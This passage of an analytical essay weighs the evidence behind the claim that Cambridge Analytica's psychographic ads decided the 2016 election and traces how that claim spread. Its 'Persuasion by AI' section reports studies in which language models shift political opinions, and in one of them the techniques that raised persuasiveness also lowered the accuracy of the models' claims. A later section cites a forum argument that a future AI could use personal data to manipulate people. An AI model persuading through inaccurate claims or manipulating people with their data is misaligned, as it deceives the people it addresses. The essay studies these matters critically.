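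Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because if Facebook had generally found better customers for one of the ads in the first two experiments, that would not have favored whichever ad matched the audience. They had also checked that the results held after controlling for age. But Facebook uses far more than age to choose who sees an ad, and it can choose differently for every combination of ad and audience. In the crossword experiment, the matched ad reached 18,210 people low in openness, while the mismatched ad reached only 8,926. Random assignment would have made these two groups nearly equal. Most of the experiment's effect came from this low-openness audience.

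The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) supports the objection. It describes simulations and a real test on an ad platform that showed the same problem, and warns marketers against treating such tests as randomised experiments. An advertiser who only wants to know which ad will do better on Facebook can still use them, since Facebook will keep choosing the audience in the same way, but they are a poor guide to whether personality was the reason one ad did better.

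The evidence is consistent with a modest effect on shoppers but does not prove one. Matz and her co-authors cited the Motherboard article as an example of how someone might abuse the method. They called its veracity "uncertain", although one of them was its main character.

### From clicks to votes

Installing a crossword app is a small commitment, and few people have strong feelings about it beforehand. Most voters, by contrast, already lean towards a party, and the other side advertises too.

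Krotzek (2019), in *Inside the Voter's Mind*, cited the Das Magazin story as a reason to test personality-matched political ads directly. He gave 199 Americans a personality test, then showed them a candidate's messages that matched their personality to varying degrees. People felt more warmly towards the candidate when the message matched their personality, but were not significantly more inclined to vote for the candidate. With so few people divided among five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

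Larger studies have found some advantage for matching. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), people rated real political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their level of openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) used 1,552 political messages shown to British Facebook users, and the advantage persisted even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. If matching works, labelling the ads may not protect anyone. However, these studies measured ratings of ads, and someone can find an ad persuasive without changing their vote.

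Krotzek also knew his participants' personalities from a questionnaire, whereas a campaign has to rely on predictions. If an ad suited to a voter's personality gains a campaign 1 percentage point over its general ad, an unsuitable one might lose it 1 point. With a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual personality, the campaign would send the right ad to 60 per cent of people and the wrong one to 40 per cent, for a net gain of 0.2 points. That is four-fifths less than it would gain with perfect predictions, and it doesn't account for the cost of writing the extra ads.

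Ordinary political ads do not change many minds. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people, using ads from the 2016 presidential race. On average, seeing an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. It moved their voting intentions by 0.7 of a percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The effects varied little between Democrats and Republicans or between kinds of ad, so a campaign has less to gain from choosing which ads to show to whom.

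Small effects can matter in an election as close as the one in 2016, but the 0.7-point effect comes from comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't. The effect of personality targeting is only what it adds to the effect of the ads a campaign would have run anyway.

Tappin and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of targeting in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested many messages on a sample of Americans, used machine learning to find which messages suited which people, and then tried the result on new participants. When all the messages were about the same policy, targeting beat alternatives such as showing everyone the single best message by an average of 70 per cent or more. This was a large relative gain, but the effect itself was small, and the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies studied. Targeting helped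 less when they used it to choose which policy each person saw a message about.

Their result suggests that targeting can work without the elaborate profiles that Nix advertised. Choosing messages by more than one characteristic, such as party and age together, brought no further gain. The method also did not depend on any theory of personality, because the researchers tested which messages worked. This makes it more like the Trump campaign's reported tests of ad variations than like targeting by the Big Five. Real campaigns seem to rely on simple divisions too. Sapiezynski and his co-authors found that in 2022, after Facebook had removed options for targeting by race and politics, advertisers spent millions of dollars targeting interests that served as substitutes.

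The experiment that comes closest to testing a whole online campaign took place during the 2020 election. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a programme that spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Trump. They randomly assigned 2 million voters in five battleground states to receive the ads or not, then checked voter records to see who had voted. Average turnout did not change, but turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall could easily be due to chance. Ads may therefore discourage a few of an opponent's supporters from voting, as Trump's campaign hoped to do in 2016, but the effect here was tiny. The trial did not measure whom people voted for.

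### Persuasion by AI

Karpf doubted that Trump's small staff could have written enough messages for 32 personality types, but a language model can now write one for every voter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies with 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT fitted to people's psychological profiles had more influence than messages without personalisation.

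Other experiments have had mixed results on how much tailoring messages matters. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), AI messages changed people's political attitudes, but customised messages did little better than a single generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. This is the best result for personalisation, but the model used demographic facts rather than a personality profile.

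In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Personalising the conversation added less than 1 percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

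These experiments with chatbots weaken one reason for dismissing the article, which is that political persuasion hardly ever works. But they do not show that the article was right to credit Trump's victory to short ads fitted to secret personality profiles. A chatbot can adapt to people without knowing their Big Five scores, because they raise their own objections in conversation and it can answer them.

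## How the story spread and what people came to believe

Most of these experiments came out too late for the article's first readers, who had to judge its claims by other press coverage of data and elections. Pentzold and Fölsche (2018) studied that coverage in *Die öffentliche Verhandlung von Big Data in politischen Kampagnen* ("The public debate about big data in political campaigns"), written for a research project funded by the German government. They analysed 153 items from 2015 to 2017 from the United States, Britain and the German-speaking countries. About four-fifths came from professional news outlets, and a third appeared in November and December 2016.

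Pentzold and Fölsche found that little of what the Swiss article reported about Cambridge Analytica was new. Politico had covered the firm's work for Ted Cruz in July 2015 and mentioned its personality profiles. That November, Sasha Issenberg described its methods in detail for Bloomberg and questioned how much they could achieve. In December the Guardian reported that the firm had harvested data on millions of Facebook users. According to Pentzold and Fölsche, none of these reports drew much response, whereas the Swiss article set off a broad debate that included summaries, criticism, interviews with people featured in the article, and speculation about the coming elections in Germany and Britain.

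Pentzold and Fölsche suggest a possible explanation. Cruz lost the nomination, so his data operation did not seem to have helped him much, whereas Trump's victory seemed to prove that the firm's methods worked, just when people wanted to know why he had won. Their point about Trump is more convincing than their point about Cruz, because all three earlier reports came out before anyone had voted in the primaries. Cruz's defeat therefore cannot explain why the reports made little impression at the time.

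The 2015 reports came out before Trump's victory, so the Swiss article mainly added Kosinski's personal story and its least supported claim, that the firm had helped Trump win.

Trump's win may not fully explain the article's impact either. The New York Times published nearly the same facts soon after the election, as a MetaFilter user pointed out, but Pentzold and Fölsche credit the Swiss article with starting the debate. Kosinski's story probably helped by giving readers a character to follow. Publishing in German probably helped too. The sample contains only one German item from the year and a half before the peak in coverage, so the subject must have been new to many of the article's first readers.

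### What the counts can show

Cambridge Analytica or its parent company appears in 38 per cent of the items. The next most frequently mentioned data firm, Civis Analytics, founded by veterans of Obama's 2012 campaign, appears in about 9 per cent. But Pentzold and Fölsche expected Cambridge Analytica to be central, and it was the only firm they searched for by name in their six newspapers. The 38 per cent therefore probably overstates its share of the debate.

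The peak in coverage also began before the article appeared. Much of the material from November 2016 was about the two campaigns' data operations or the failure of the forecasts, and would have been published without Grassegger and Krogerus's article.

The study cannot measure how many people the article reached. Pentzold and Fölsche added Google results to their sample of newspaper articles, but only if a result contained a new aspect or argument. They counted the Swiss article once, though it kept turning up in reprints and translations. This is a sensible way to collect the full range of opinions, but a view repeated by a thousand people might appear in the sample no more often than a view held by one. They found optimists, sceptics, pessimists and people issuing warnings, with no dominant view.

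They also noticed that journalists, analysts and campaign managers in this debate discussed voters as sources of data and as targets, but hardly ever as people who act. The Swiss article follows the same pattern, since Grassegger and Krogerus did not quote any Trump voters on why they chose him.

Neither Das Magazin nor Motherboard seems to have released figures for readers or shares, and Kosinski gives no numbers for his claim that the article was the most widely discussed in the German press that year. The reprints are better evidence that it spread. Grassegger lists versions in the Italian weekly Internazionale, the Norwegian site NRKbeta, the Japanese magazine Sekai and Mominoun. Diplomat Magazine, based in the Netherlands, published Grassegger and Krogerus's text and ran it again a year later because the case was back in the news. A Greek think tank reprinted it as *Big Data and the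 Future of Democracy*, with the subtitle "The Matrix world behind the Brexit and the US Elections". Motherboard also included the story in a list of its best work of 2017. Editors in many countries thought the story worth printing, but the reprints don't show how many people read or believed it.

### How the claim grew

The Outline's early summary strengthened the claim despite its caution. Its writer called the story "inconclusive", and staff who tried Kosinski's personality predictor on themselves got mixed results. But the line under the headline suggested that personality data "might have been the key" to Trump's victory, and in the last paragraph the writer treated the polls' failure as support for the theory.

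The Outline also wrongly reported in its summary that Kogan registered a company called Cambridge Analytica after Kosinski turned him down. In the Swiss article, SCL set up Cambridge Analytica, and Kogan's company was separate. The mistake made the link between the research and the election look much more direct, because it presented the man who had asked for Kosinski's data as the founder of the firm that worked for Trump.

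In February 2017 the website Scout published a far bolder version of the story. Anderson and Horvath (2017), in *The Rise of the Weaponized AI Propaganda Machine*, predicted that the elections of 2018 and 2020 would be "a battle of automated behavior change" instead of a contest of ideas. Grassegger and Krogerus had asked whether the firm's methods influenced the result, but Anderson and Horvath wrote that the firm had "helped elect" Trump and "secured a win" for the Leave campaign in Britain. The blogger Patrick Durusau (2017) reposted their opening, which quotes Jonathan Albright, a data scientist at Elon University, describing "a propaganda machine". Albright had been researching fake news sites, which are different from ads tailored to a person's Big Five scores.

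Scout also turned the story into one about artificial intelligence. Grassegger and Krogerus had called Cambridge Analytica a "Big Data company" and had not mentioned AI. The new label had some basis, since the firm did use machine learning, though of an ordinary kind. The prediction about 2020 has not held up well, since the online ads in Aggarwal and colleagues' trial changed turnout very little that year.

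The new label caught on quickly. A PC Magazine column, *Meet The Weaponized Propaganda AI That Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* (April 2017), borrowed Scout's phrase and described Cambridge Analytica as a specialist in "the mass manipulation of thought". Its title recalls the Swiss article's claim that, with enough Likes, a model could surpass what people thought they knew about themselves. The Swiss article made that claim about Kosinski's academic research, but the column attributed the ability to Cambridge Analytica.

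The New York Review of Books published a better-informed account in mid-2017. Its reviewer thought Facebook had been essential to Trump's victory because of the tools it offered every advertiser. The campaign uploaded lists of known supporters, had Facebook match these to user accounts, searched for other users who resembled those supporters, and tested ads on them.

The review also includes a denial that predates the others. In mid-December 2016, about six weeks before Motherboard published the English version, Matt Oczkowski of Cambridge Analytica told a panel hosted by Google that "we actually didn't do any psychographics with the Trump campaign". He explained that the firm had joined too late, because such profiles took longer to prepare than the five months it had. Before the election, a spokesperson for the firm had put Trump's chance of winning at 20 per cent, a low estimate for a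 company believed to know how to steer voters.

However, the review credited Facebook ads without adequate evidence, much as others had credited psychographics. A campaign official had predicted that negative ads would badly damage Clinton's turnout, and the reviewer added, "And it did." The evidence was that Clinton received about 70,000 fewer votes in Detroit than Obama had in 2012. That is a large drop, but the vote totals don't show that the ads caused it.

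### The claim after 2018

Carole Cadwalladr, a features writer at The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, began covering the firm for the Guardian in February 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Cambridge Analytica*. That spring, British reporting on the firm's work for the Leave campaigns and on how data companies collected information started what Pentzold and Fölsche count as a second wave of debate, after the one that followed the Swiss article. A year later Cadwalladr published Wylie's account of the harvested Facebook data.

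Later summaries tended to put the well-documented misuse of data next to the unproven claim that Cambridge Analytica was responsible for Trump's win. The introduction to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's interview *In Conversation with Carole Cadwalladr* credits her with exposing the misuse of data from 87 million users, then describes the firm as being "behind Trump's 2016 presidential campaign". "Behind" could mean that the firm worked for the campaign or that it ran it. An April 2018 WikiTribune article, which the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society reposted as HIIG's *The ethics of big data, Facebook & Cambridge Analytica* (2018), went further and described the data as a means of "precise targeting to help Donald J. Trump win". In the same article, Jörg Pohle, a researcher at the institute, said the firm was getting bad press "because of Donald Trump". Pentzold and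 Fölsche had reached a similar conclusion about the attention the firm received in 2016.

Rinehart (2024), in *Cambridge Analytica, a Redux*, compares the affair to a Greek tragedy in which the 2016 election was the reversal of fortune and the scandal of March 2018 was the moment of discovery, when people thought they finally understood what had happened. He blames the scandal for much of the public's turn against technology companies. By June 2018 California had also passed a privacy law that cited the firm's misuse of personal data as one of its reasons, which holds up whether or not the data changed any votes.

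The comparison is a good one, but Grassegger and Krogerus had already supplied the discovery in December 2016. Rinehart also writes that the New York Times confirmed his doubts roughly a year after he published them in 2018. The article he quotes, which reports the executives' admission about psychographics, actually appeared in March 2017, a year before the scandal. The newspaper had therefore already printed the correction when the claim came back in 2018, but the correction did little to stop it.

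The 2019 documentary *The Great Hack* retold the scandal, and Grassegger's own list of media appearances, in *Hannes Grassegger*, includes a Swiss television report about it.

Some researchers treated the claim as background knowledge. Bemmann, Mayer and Mayer wrote in *Leveraging Mobile Sensing Technology for Societal Change Towards more Sustainable Behavior* (2023) that psychological targeting had played "a major, if not deciding, role" in both Trump's election and the Brexit vote. Their source for the firm's influence was a 2017 newspaper article headlined "Did Cambridge Analytica influence the Brexit vote and the US election?"

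The mistake mattered to the argument of Bemmann and colleagues, who proposed using smartphones to encourage greener behaviour. They suggested tailoring environmental messages to people's personalities, partly because they thought Cambridge Analytica had demonstrated "the power of such technology". They asked whether using it for a good cause would be ethical, but not whether it would work as well as they supposed.

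*Is AI Safety Dropping the Ball on Privacy*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate the risks of AI, argued that personal data could help a future AI manipulate people. It gave Cambridge Analytica as an example of microtargeting that had already had large consequences. Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer, replied that experiments on political advertising showed that the firm's data was far too crude to have had any effect. The post's author called the mistake embarrassing and deleted the line.

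Gwern overcorrected by also saying that the Trump campaign had not used Cambridge Analytica, when the campaign did hire the firm. Rinehart similarly dismisses Cambridge Analytica as "vaporware", a product that does not exist, although the ICO found real data and working models on the firm's computers.

Another commenter on LessWrong objected that microtargeting could still be very effective. Showing that Cambridge Analytica was a bad example does not refute that separate claim. The author kept the rest of the argument about privacy.

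### Measuring belief

These examples show that the claim survived, but not how many people believe it. Even with a good survey, it would be hard to measure how much of that belief came from the Swiss article. Anyone questioned after March 2018 could have picked up the idea from the scandal, the film or a conversation about either. A 2017 survey could have compared readers of the article with non-readers, but people who chose to read a long piece about Facebook and personal data were probably already more worried about the subject. To isolate the article's effect, someone would have had to show it to a random half of a group before the scandal and then compare what the two halves believed.

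The wording of a survey also matters. Someone who thinks targeted ads have a small effect can reasonably agree that they influence voters without thinking that Cambridge Analytica decided an election. A survey should ask separately about the respondent and about other people, because people tend to think that the media sway others more than themselves. This tendency, called the third-person effect, may have made the Swiss article easier to believe, especially for readers outside the United States, who could accept that secret ads had manipulated millions of Americans without believing that anything similar had worked on them.

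### Whether alarm helped the firm

One criticism of the coverage is that it served as advertising for the firm. Pentzold and Fölsche thought that commercial analysts' marketing rhetoric seemed to have shaped the public's fascination with campaign data, and they cited the Swiss article as an example of that fascination. A commenter on *Is AI Safety Dropping the Ball on Privacy* argued that exaggerating Cambridge Analytica's effects helped the firm win clients. The commenter added that nobody had needed an accurate model of the post's author to give them a false belief about the firm.

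The argument is plausible because the same claim can appear in a warning and an advertisement. Grassegger and Krogerus took the 220 million profiles and the two gun ads from Nix's sales talk. These details frightened their readers but might have attracted a politician looking for a consultant. Nix and his colleagues were most prominent in the weeks around Trump's victory, and after the Swiss article appeared, journalists wrote more about the firm's supposed campaigns around the world. By mid-2017, according to The New York Review of Books, SCL was seeking contracts with at least a dozen American government agencies.

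It is hard to tell how much the alarm contributed to this. A firm that had worked for the winning candidate would have attracted clients anyway, and Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, had sat on Cambridge Analytica's board. The publicity also attracted sceptical reporters and regulators. By March 2017 the firm was retracting some of its boasts, and a year later it closed. Pentzold and Fölsche thought the heavy criticism had probably contributed to the retractions, but could not tell whether the firm's new, modest account of itself was any closer to the truth.

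In *Cambridge Analytica Explained* (April 2017), the campaign group Privacy International considered it "very unlikely" that the firm had swung either vote. It noted that people who had asked the firm for their data had found no psychographic scores in it. It also noted that every candidate in 2016 used some kind of profiling and that Clinton had more than 60 mathematicians and analysts, which makes it harder to credit one firm with the result.

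Privacy International told readers they should "definitely be worried". Much of its evidence was unrelated to Cambridge Analytica. The company Dstillery had tracked 16,000 people at the Iowa caucuses through their phones and matched them with their online profiles, and Marco Rubio's campaign had made $504,651 by renting out its list of supporters. Profiling can reveal things people never chose to disclose, such as their sexual orientation. An inaccurate profile can still count against someone applying for a loan, a flat or a job.

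The weak results for personality targeting do not make these harms less serious, because none of them depends on an ad changing anyone's vote. Privacy International's case is weaker when it warns that campaigns could use such profiles to "manipulate the masses". That would require the profiles to change behaviour on a large scale, and the group had said earlier in the same piece that Cambridge Analytica only claimed it could do this.
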